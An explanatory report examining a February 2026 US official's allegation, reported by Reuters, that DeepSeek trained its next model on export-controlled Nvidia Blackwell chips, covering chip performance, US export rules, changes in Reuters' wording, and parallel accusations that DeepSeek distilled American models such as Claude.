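# What a US Official Alleged About DeepSeek's Use of Nvidia Blackwell Chips in February 2026

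## What were DeepSeek, Nvidia's Blackwell and the US chip ban in early 2026?

On 23 February 2026, an unnamed senior Trump administration official alleged that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its next model on Blackwell chips from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The allegation appeared in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). US export controls barred those chips from China, so the allegation, if true, could mean that American law was broken.

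### DeepSeek and its 2025 models

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. It became famous for V3, a general-purpose language model released in December 2024, and R1, a model released in January 2025 that works through a problem at length before answering. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of the field, puts R1's reasoning on par with that of o1, a model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT.

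The model's low cost and the hardware used to train it unsettled people. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for $5.576 million. The survey's estimate for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, is $50–100 million. California Insider's *Trump Tells Xi US Will Ship Nvidia H200 Chips to ‘Approved Customers’* (2025) describes the H800 as a degraded version of the H100 that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers. A Chinese laboratory had apparently come close to the American leaders with hardware that was supposed to hold it back. Markets fell, and Reuters describes a growing concern in Washington that China could catch up despite the restrictions.

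The $5.576 million figure is the number of chip-hours in the final training run multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report says it leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Likewise, the 2,048 chips are the ones used for one run, not DeepSeek's total stock.

Suspicion of DeepSeek was already high when the official spoke. In late January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department about documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reported his charge that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help and that the Chinese military later used the resulting models. Nvidia helped DeepSeek get the most out of H800s for R1, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).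 The Information had already reported a more serious charge, that DeepSeek had smuggled chips into China to train its next model. Reuters presented the official's statement as the US government's first confirmation that DeepSeek had used such chips.

### What an AI chip does

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. V3 has 671 billion of them but uses only about 37 billion for any one piece of text, because it splits the work among many specialised sub-networks (a "mixture of experts"). Training means finding good values for the weights. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The software then measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts the weights so that the error would have been slightly smaller. Almost all of this is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, and AI chips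 are built to do huge numbers of these operations in parallel.

DeepSeek's account of how it trained V3 is believable on its face. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the company's hardware, reports that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, which is about 300 years of work for one chip, or 54 days for the 2,048 it used. Each chip would have performed about 390 trillion operations a second, well within what that generation of Nvidia chips can do. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for the whole training, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Neither calculation can show what other chips DeepSeek had,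 or what it used for experiments.

That long first stage is called pre-training. Post-training then turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. Engineers show the model examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks and reward the better attempts. For V3, post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the total. R1 relied far more on the rewarded attempts, and its skill at reasoning came from them.

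Running the finished model for users, called inference, places different demands on a chip. The model generates one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch weights and stored data about the conversation so far from its memory. Zhao and colleagues explain that memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, then quickly becomes the limit. A large AI company needs chips for training, inference and research. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its computing power for research rather than for training or serving its public models.

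A company can pre-train a model on one kind of chip, post-train it on another and serve it to users on a third, so "trained on Blackwells" could refer to nearly all the work behind the model or a small part of it.

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download them, run the models on their own machines and inspect them, which OpenAI does not allow with its leading models. The weights contain no explicit record of the machines used in training.

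### Hopper, Blackwell and Ascend

Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips includes the H100, the H800 and the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 for data centres. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line, whose best chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C.

The table compares one chip from each family. The H200's memory figures come from Nvidia's product page and its arithmetic speed from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The B200's figures are one-eighth of those Nvidia gives for an eight-chip system, with the memory figures taken from Nvidia (2026), a datasheet. The Ascend figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, except for memory speed, which comes from TrendForce (2025). The arithmetic speeds are "dense" speeds, which are half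 the "sparse" speeds Nvidia often advertises. A chip reaches sparse speeds only when it can skip zeros in the calculation.

| Chip | Family | Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Hopper | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | Blackwell | 2,250 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Ascend | 780 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |

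A B200's peak arithmetic speed is about 2.3 times that of an H200 and nearly three times that of a 910C, though real workloads fall short of these peaks by varying amounts. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Blackwell is about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 for training and five times as fast for inference, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Part of the gap in inference probably arises because Blackwell can calculate with very short 4-bit numbers and Hopper cannot.

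Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910Cs and reaches about 300 quadrillion operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis. That is faster than Nvidia's GB200 system, though Tom's Hardware reports that it uses four times as much power. A country with plenty of electricity can tolerate this, provided Huawei can make enough chips.

### The rules in February 2026

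The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the limits. Nvidia responded by making weaker chips for the Chinese market, including the H800 and later the H20.

In August 2025 President Trump said he might allow Nvidia to sell China a scaled-down Blackwell chip. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) pointed out that the rumoured chip, the B30A, would have had half the performance of a B300 at half the price, so a buyer could get the same performance for the same money by ordering twice as many. By November the administration had decided against the sale. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) quotes Trump as reserving the most advanced chips for the United States alone.

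A month later, on 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the older-generation H200 to "approved customers" in China, with the US government taking 25%. The offer excluded Blackwell and Rubin, the generation due after it (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). The Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules in January, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, while faster chips still faced a presumption of denial. One of the limits was a memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes a second, which the B200 exceeds but the H200 does not.

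On the day of the allegation, the US banned exports of Blackwells to China and allowed exports of H200s in principle, but H200 shipments had stalled over the conditions attached to the approvals.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Some 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong, according to the article, because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports.

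### The argument in Washington

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted to sell American chips to China. They reasoned that sales would take customers from Huawei and give it less reason to redouble its efforts to catch up with Nvidia, while a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and the revenue to build better Ascend chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding China was "a disservice to our country". Trump seems to have found a related point persuasive. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports, citing a person familiar with the deliberations, that the president concluded selling the H200 carried a lower risk because Huawei already offered systems of comparable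 performance.

Opponents, called "China hawks" in news reports, feared that chips sold for commercial use would strengthen China's military and that sales would give up the American lead in AI. They also disputed the premise about Huawei. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, the computing power behind a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country needs very large numbers of good chips. On this view, Huawei cannot fill the gap soon, and American sales would relieve a real shortage in China.

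Much of the disagreement is over that question of fact. Huawei's individual chips were behind Nvidia's. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the 910C a score of 12,032 on the processing measure that US regulators use, against 15,840 for the H200. But Huawei could compete with complete systems, as CloudMatrix showed. The remaining issue was volume, which is why the Carnegie Endowment thought that whether the US sold a few hundred thousand H200s or several million mattered more than whether it sold any. It cites an estimate that China would buy more than 2 million in a year if nothing limited sales.

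China later restricted imports of the H200 to depend less on American technology. This suggests that it would keep building up its own chipmakers even without an American ban, which counts against the case that Sacks and Huang made. The restrictions also meant that far fewer chips reached the mainland than the hawks had feared.

Chris McGuire, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the Blackwell allegation showed the danger of exporting any AI chips to China, because companies willing to break export controls would hardly respect a condition against helping the Chinese military. Saif Khan, another former Biden official, said that reliance on smuggled Blackwells exposed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese-made chips. Both took the official's claim as true. If it was, Khan's point is harder for the White House to answer, since a company with enough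 Ascend chips would have had little reason to take the risk.

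## What exactly did the official tell Reuters?

Reuters reported the official's statement in two stories. It published the first on 23 February 2026 and then revised it. The second, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), followed two days later and added a new claim. The only full remark that either story quotes from the official is that US policy is "we're not shipping Blackwells to China". The reporters paraphrased the rest, so a word like "likely" may be the official's own or the reporters' way of conveying doubt. Some retellings quote the official at greater length, but those quotations come from neither story.

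### The claims and how firmly the official put them

| Claim | Wording on 23 February | Strength | Wording on 25 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used Blackwells for its next model | the model "was trained on" Blackwell | Flat assertion | the same |
| The chips are in Inner Mongolia | "likely clustered" at DeepSeek's data centre there | Probable | "a cluster in mainland China" |
| DeepSeek will hide the signs | the US "believes" it "will remove the technical indicators" | The government's expectation | "may seek to remove" them |
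| This breaks US rules | it "could represent" a violation | Possible | it "appears to violate" them |
| DeepSeek copied from American models | the model "likely relied on" distillation | Probable | no mention |
| DeepSeek will credit Huawei | no mention | Flat assertion about a plan | it "plans to publicly claim" Huawei training |

The training claim is the only accusation in the first story without a hedge, but it is ambiguous. Reuters writes in the opening sentence that the model was "trained on" Blackwell, and later refers to the model that the chips "helped train", which would also fit if other chips did part of the work. Brief post-training on Blackwells would fit "helped train" and arguably "trained on" as well. Evidence that DeepSeek did most of the work on other hardware would refute the claim that the model was trained mainly on Blackwells, but not the claim that they helped train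 it.

The wording on location also varied. In the earliest version, which Deccan Herald carried, the Blackwells were "likely part of a cluster" in Inner Mongolia, so the site could also hold other chips. In later versions, they were "likely clustered" there. In both, "likely" most naturally applies to where the Blackwells are, and the sentence presupposes that DeepSeek has a data centre in the region.

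The claim about technical indicators is a forecast that the official attributed to the US government as a whole. For it to come true, a finished model or its documentation would have to carry signs of American chips, and DeepSeek would have to be able to remove them. The claim also makes the accusation harder to test, because finding no signs could mean either that DeepSeek removed them or that there were never any to remove. Commentators later called the signs "fingerprints", a word that appears in neither Reuters story.

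In the version of the Reuters report that Deccan Herald printed, the official emphasised that DeepSeek's "possession of the chips could represent an export control violation". Reuters later dropped that sentence, leaving the words "could represent a violation" only in the opening line, where they read as the reporters' own interpretation. Someone who read only the later version might therefore conclude that the official never raised the legal question. The "could" was appropriate because the legal position depends partly on how the chips reached DeepSeek, which the official would not discuss.

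The first story did not name DeepSeek's latest model but described it as "set to be released as soon as next week". The wording leaves unclear whether that timing came from the official or from Reuters' other reporting. Readers have generally taken the model to be V4, which DeepSeek released in preview on 24 April, 60 days after the interview. However, V4 consists of two models of very different sizes, and the official referred to a single model.

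The missed date does little to weaken the claim about chips. Release dates slip, and Reuters noted on 25 February that people had expected V4 around the Lunar New Year holiday, so the official (if the timing came from the official) was not the only one to get it wrong. The error does count slightly against the idea that Washington had a source who knew DeepSeek's plans well.

### From "not previously reported" to "confirmation"

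Newspapers carried at least three versions of the first story. The earliest described the news as "not previously reported" and quoted no outside experts. A middle version kept that description and added Saif Khan's comment about China's shortage of chips. The last version also cited Chris McGuire and replaced "not previously reported" with the narrower claim that Reuters was first to report the US government's "confirmation" that DeepSeek had the chips. It credited The Information with the earlier report of smuggling.

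The Information deserved the credit, since Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) had summarised its report in December, more than two months before the official spoke. But "confirmation" implies that someone checked The Information's account against separate evidence, which the Reuters story does not establish. The official gave no evidence and would not explain how the government knew. Washington may have had its own intelligence, or it may have relied on some of the same people who had talked to The Information, in which case the two reports would not be independent.

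The last sentence of the final version also makes a firmer claim than the official did. It reports that the government has confirmed the use of the chips in DeepSeek's "Inner Mongolia-based facility", and omits the "likely" that qualifies the location earlier in the story.

The official also did not say that anyone had smuggled the chips. The claim of smuggling came from The Information's reporting and from Khan, who spoke of "smuggled Blackwells" as if the matter were settled. McGuire accused China's leading AI companies of "brazenly violating" the controls, while the official had described a possible violation by one company. Both men were drawing lessons for policy, and neither offered his own evidence of where the chips were.

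### The follow-up of 25 February

The second story mainly reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had not shown V4 to Nvidia or to AMD, the other large American maker of AI chips, but had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks to adapt their software to it. Developers usually share an unreleased model with the big chipmakers so that it runs well from the first day, and DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia's engineers before. Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek had changed its approach. Ben Bajarin, who heads the research firm Creative Strategies, thought it was probably part of a Chinese government effort to disadvantage American hardware, though he thought the effort would hardly hurt Nvidia and AMD.

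Reuters then repeated the official's accusation, with the addition that DeepSeek planned to say publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei's chips. Such a plan would give DeepSeek a reason to put Huawei forward and keep Nvidia at a distance, which could explain the news about early access. But early access is about running a finished model efficiently. DeepSeek could have trained V4 on Nvidia chips, on Ascends or on a mixture and still have wanted it to run well on Ascends, since many Chinese customers would have little else. The two sources' account is therefore no evidence either way about the chips used in training.

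The prediction that DeepSeek "will remove" the indicators also became the weaker "may seek to remove", while "could represent" a violation became the stronger "appears to violate". These changes may be no more than editing, as Reuters did not report that the official had learned anything new in the two days between the stories.

The Huawei prediction is the easiest part of the statement to check, because it concerns something DeepSeek would say in public. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations points out that DeepSeek named its training chips in its report on V3 but not in its report on V4. So DeepSeek did not make the predicted claim in the most obvious place for it. Some journalists made the claim anyway. For example, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* said that DeepSeek had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

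### The immediate responses

Nvidia declined to comment on the first story, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department answered Reuters' questions. Commerce's silence meant that the agency that runs the export controls had not endorsed the unnamed official's accusation. DeepSeek's silence is harder to interpret, because an innocent company that habitually ignored the foreign press would also have said nothing. According to The News, DeepSeek had not immediately replied when Reuters asked about a different accusation eleven days earlier, and it did not respond to the follow-up either.

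The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "drawing ideological lines, overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade. It did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips.

On 24 February a Reuters journalist asked Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, whether the account was accurate and whether Chinese firms could use Blackwells without violating the controls, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026). Mao replied, "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned", and referred to China's known position on American chip exports. She gave much the same answer when Agence France-Presse asked about a recent accusation against DeepSeek by the American AI company Anthropic. So the Chinese government neither confirmed nor denied the claim about Blackwells that week.

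### What distillation is

The official also alleged that the new model "likely relied on" distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Distillation normally means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Researchers commonly cite a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean for the idea, as Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, did in testimony to the Senate.

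In its classic form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. If a text breaks off after "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6% and "Melbourne" 2%. The smaller numbers show which wrong answers are nearly right. Training adjusts the student to reduce −Σ p(x) log q(x), where p(x) is the teacher's probability for each token x and q(x) is the student's. For a given teacher, this sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

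A company that uses a rival's model over the internet usually sees only the finished text. It can still write many questions, collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them one token at a time. In the formula, p(x) is then 1 for the token the teacher generated and 0 for every other token. The student gets less information from each token, but it can still learn how the teacher works through problems, especially if the answers include the reasoning.

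Reuters described distillation differently, as having an established model "evaluate the quality of the answers" that a newer model produces. The established model's scores determine which answers are rewarded in post-training, and the newer model doesn't have to train on any of the established model's text. This is a real technique that people sometimes count as distillation, but Reuters's definition leaves out the usual case, in which the newer model does train on that text.

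Distillation is not improper in itself. Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. DeepSeek has also written openly about using the method. According to Asia Times, DeepSeek's paper on V4 describes a stage in which the model writes its own responses and ten "teacher" models help to correct them. Mentioning distillation in a paper is therefore not an admission of wrongdoing. The dispute is over whether the teachers included American models whose owners forbid such use.

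### What OpenAI and Anthropic alleged that month

OpenAI had been making this complaint since early 2025. Both OpenAI and Microsoft claimed soon after R1's release that DeepSeek had partly trained it on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). The article is from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a harder line on China.

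On 12 February 2026, eleven days before the official spoke, OpenAI renewed the charge in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences, according to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. It also said that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically, as The News reported. Bloomberg reported that the purpose was to train the next generation of R1, a claim close to the official's about an unreleased model.

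Anthropic published its own accusation on 23 February, the day of the official's interview. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was the smallest by far:

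| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |

The DeepSeek accounts sent Claude three kinds of prompts. Some tested reasoning across many kinds of task, including prompts that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the thinking that might have led to an answer already given. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that its scores could guide another model's training, the arrangement Reuters described. A third set asked for harmless-sounding replies to questions about topics such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from subjects that China censors.

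Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, the data attached to requests and, in some cases, other companies that had noticed the same users. For DeepSeek, it traced accounts to specific researchers. This is much more detail than the official gave about the chips. But outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls.

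At a generous 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which it pre-trained V3. They could not have replaced pre-training, but they could have mattered in post-training, where a modest number of good examples can change how a model behaves. Anthropic counted only the exchanges it had detected on its own service, and it did not identify which DeepSeek model they were used to train.

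Reuters described the official as "echoing" what OpenAI and Anthropic had alleged. The official could have made this part of the statement after reading OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's announcement, without any secret intelligence, so it should not count as a third, independent source.

### What came out later

US officials pressed the accusation harder over the following months. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote a memo in April about Chinese campaigns to extract the capabilities of American models. That month, the State Department also sent embassies a cable about the risks of models distilled from American ones.

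The strongest official statement came in September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek by name of running organised distillation campaigns since at least 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the targets as Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, the models of the four companies the official had mentioned in February. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of about $5.6 million excludes the cost of the data it obtained through distillation.

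Three agencies speaking on the record are more credible than one unnamed official, but they linked DeepSeek's campaigns to R1 and V3. Both models were already public when the official spoke, and the official's claim was about the next one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers that month. It attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026, or about 860,000 a day. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched its entire February total in about four hours. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had been quietly passing some of its own customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers to them, and saving exchanges for training. The total probably includes many exchanges that served customers as well as data collection, so it may overstate how much DeepSeek wanted for training alone.

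These exchanges took place about three months after V4's preview release, so they cannot have shaped that version, but they make it more believable that DeepSeek used American models in the same way earlier. The official's "likely" still seems about right for V4. There is evidence of the practice before and after its release, and OpenAI's memo concerned a model then in preparation, but nobody has publicly traced particular outputs from those models into V4.

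### What DeepSeek and Beijing answered

DeepSeek has said little. Republic World's *US State Dept Orders Global Warning About Alleged AI Thefts by DeepSeek* cites an earlier statement by the company that V3 learned from naturally occurring web data, and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI. Unintentional use is a real possibility, because by 2024 people had posted a lot of ChatGPT-generated text on the web, and any company that collected web pages on a large scale would have collected some of it. That could explain why a model sometimes resembles ChatGPT, but not fraudulent accounts or automated requests. The statement is also only about V3 and OpenAI, so it doesn't address Anthropic's charges or the claim about the newer model.

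None of the six companies that the US agencies named in September responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

The Chinese government first professed ignorance, then disputed the accusations. In April the foreign ministry called them "groundless". Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the commerce ministry used the same word after the September advisory and added that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in America. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the ministry had earlier combined a flat denial with the same defence in the dispute about Moonshot.

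The two arguments are compatible, though the second does not address the American complaint. Developers commonly distil models they own or have permission to use, but OpenAI and Anthropic object to a competitor using false identities to take their models' outputs, against their terms of use.

### Why distillation and chips are separate questions

The Blackwell claim is about which chips DeepSeek used for training, while distillation is about where some of the training data came from. DeepSeek could have trained on Blackwells using only its own data, distilled Claude on chips it had bought legally, or done both or neither. Anthropic's account logs don't show what hardware DeepSeek owns, and a shipping record for Blackwells wouldn't show what text it trained on. Unauthorised distillation breaches the American companies' terms of use, while the export controls govern the chips.

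FDD and Anthropic nonetheless connect the two, in opposite ways. FDD treats distillation as a way around the chip restrictions, because a company that copies a stronger model's answers can reach the same level with less computing than it would need alone. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits distillation. It adds that outsiders who don't know about the copying wrongly take China's progress as proof that export controls have failed.

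Both can be partly right. Collecting the answers takes DeepSeek little computing, since Claude runs on machines that Anthropic uses. Training a large model on those answers takes chips, and a long programme of training on graded attempts takes many more. Neither FDD nor Anthropic gives a figure for how much copying reduces the total number of chips needed.

If distilling American models saves a great deal of computing, DeepSeek could have built a good model with fewer or weaker chips, so the model's quality is poor evidence that the company secretly used Blackwells. The official's two accusations therefore compete to some extent as explanations of the same success. Both may still be true, but evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models does not make it more likely that it trained on Blackwells.

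## What did the official leave unsaid, and has Washington said more since?

The official declined to tell Reuters how the US government got its information, how DeepSeek got the Blackwells, or how the news would affect a decision on whether to let DeepSeek buy H200s. Neither story includes other basic facts, such as the number of chips, and Reuters did not report whether its journalists had asked about them.

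### The three refusals

How the government knew matters most, because different sources could support different parts of the accusation. A distributor's sales records might show that servers went to a buyer connected to DeepSeek, but not what anyone ran on them. An engineer at DeepSeek could know which chips trained the model without knowing how they entered the country. Satellite images could show a new data centre in Inner Mongolia but not the chips inside it.

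The official stated the training as fact but hedged about the chips' location. That fits a source who knew about DeepSeek's work on the model, or a second-hand account, better than it fits satellite images or a shipment tracked to its address. But this is a guess based on a few words, some of which may be the reporters' own.

The official "declined to say" how DeepSeek got the chips, and may have known or not known. If Washington didn't know how DeepSeek got them, it had probably not learned of the chips by tracing sales, and it would have had trouble saying who, if anyone, had broken the law.

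An answer about the H200s would have given some idea of how seriously the government took the accusation, because refusing those chips was the obvious penalty for a company that had obtained better ones against the rules. Promising a refusal would have meant announcing a decision before the Commerce Department, which handles the licences, and ruling one out would have made the accusation look unimportant.

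### The missing details

A single eight-chip server would make it true that DeepSeek had Blackwells, but it would not be enough to train a leading model. The chips that trained V3 ran at about 39% of their peak 16-bit speed. At the same fraction of peak, about 900 B200s could have done V3's pre-training in the 54 days it took, while one eight-chip server would have needed more than 16 years. V4-Pro is much larger than V3 and presumably took more work. So if "trained on" means most of the training, the official was talking about at least many hundreds of chips, and probably thousands. If the chips only "helped train" the model, a few dozen might have been enough.

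The official also didn't specify the type of Blackwell chip. Nvidia uses the Blackwell design in gaming and workstation cards too, which are far less useful for training a large model. Reuters called the Blackwell Nvidia's most advanced AI chip, so the official presumably meant the data-centre versions, but those range from single B200s to GB200 systems that fill a rack.

Knowing when the chips arrived would help show how DeepSeek could have used them. For a release in early 2026, DeepSeek would probably have begun pre-training the model in 2025. Blackwells that reached Inner Mongolia in January 2026 would have come too late for most of that work, though DeepSeek could still have used them for post-training.

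Reuters did not mention any document or photograph, or name the agency behind the judgement. "The U.S. believes" could refer to a joint assessment by several intelligence agencies, the view of one office in the Commerce Department, or the opinion of a few people in the White House. The official also gave no level of confidence (low, moderate or high), which American intelligence agencies usually attach to their judgements.

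By contrast, John Moolenaar signed his January letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published. He cited Nvidia's own records, so the company could dispute particular passages.

### How much is an unnamed official's word worth?

"Senior Trump administration official" could describe many people across the White House and several departments. Reuters knows who the person was, and a news agency of its standing would not normally use that label unless the person was senior and its editors thought they were in a position to know. Even so, the relevant agencies may not have agreed with the accusation, and the official may have seen only a summary of the evidence.

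Governments often have good reasons to hide how they know something. If an employee of DeepSeek or one of its suppliers had talked, a few details might let the Chinese authorities identify and imprison that person. If American agencies had intercepted messages, revealing this could prompt DeepSeek to move to a safer channel. An allied government might have shared the information on condition of secrecy. There might also have been a criminal investigation, and the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement about another case that they do not typically comment on ongoing investigations. These are reasons to say little about a true claim, but an official with weak evidence would also prefer to say little, so the secrecy is not evidence for or against the accusation.

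The official may also have had reasons to speak. The administration was divided over selling chips to China, and an opponent of H200 sales would gain from a story about a Chinese company that ignored the rules. A defender of the administration might have wanted to shape the story, since the remark that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China" puts the responsibility on DeepSeek and its suppliers rather than on a White House that had relaxed the rules for H200s a month earlier. And if the official really expected DeepSeek to credit Huawei, it made sense to speak first, because a leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would have made the export controls look ineffective.

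These motives don't make the accusation false, but they make it easier to imagine an official stating it more firmly than the evidence justified, particularly since an unnamed person faces few consequences for being wrong. The administration may also have authorised the interview. Administrations sometimes brief reporters anonymously to make an accusation without having to defend it formally. Reuters did not report whether that happened here.

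The "confirmation" in the final version of the story is therefore one official's word. Nine months later, Will DePue looked for traces of Nvidia chips in the weights of Chinese models. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, he still wrote that the officials' allegations had come without published technical evidence.

How much the interview should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely an official was to make the accusation if it was true than if it was false. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gave The Information's earlier report an even chance of being right, and thought the official four times as likely to make the accusation if DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells as if it had not. The reader's estimate should then rise from 50% to 80%. If the official was only passing on what the same informants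 had told The Information, the ratio falls towards one and the estimate should hardly change.

### The accusation of June 2025

Another unnamed official, from the State Department, had already accused DeepSeek of getting round the chip controls, in Reuters' *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* (2025), published on 23 June. That official asked for anonymity to discuss government information. The table compares the two interviews. For the first, it uses the full text that the Pakistani business magazine Profit reprinted.

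| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A senior State Department official | A senior Trump administration official |
| Chips | "Large volumes" of H100s | Blackwells, with no quantity |
| Route | Attempts to use shell companies in Southeast Asia and to reach data centres there remotely | Declined to say |
| Violation | Declined to say whether DeepSeek had successfully evaded the controls | "Could represent" a violation |
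| Evidence offered about chips | None | None |
| Nvidia's response | DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s | Declined to comment |

The 2025 official said more about methods and did offer some evidence for a separate allegation, that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the People's Liberation Army and related organisations, the official said. Reuters could not verify this.

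The statements about chips are harder to reconcile. The official claimed that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s, which the US had restricted since 2022, but would not say whether the company had evaded the controls. One explanation is that "access" included renting. At the time, Chinese companies could legally use restricted chips in many other countries over the internet, so a company could have access to many H100s without importing any.

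Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s obtained after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 claimed by the head of another AI company. If those people were independent of the State Department official, their accounts support the official's basic accusation, though perhaps not the "large volumes". That is some reason to take the later accusation seriously too. But Reuters could not verify the number of chips, and one partly supported claim is limited evidence that unnamed officials are reliable about DeepSeek.

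Nvidia disputed the 2025 claim. Its spokesman said the company's review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". This agrees with DeepSeek's own account of V3, but Nvidia might not know which chips DeepSeek used if servers passed through several resellers. In February 2026 the company made no such denial. Little can be inferred from the change, because Moolenaar's letter had just raised Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek with its regulator, and Nvidia's lawyers may have wanted it to say as little as possible.

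Reuters also asked the 2025 official whether sanctions on DeepSeek would follow. The official said the department had "nothing to announce at this time".

### How US agencies look for diverted chips

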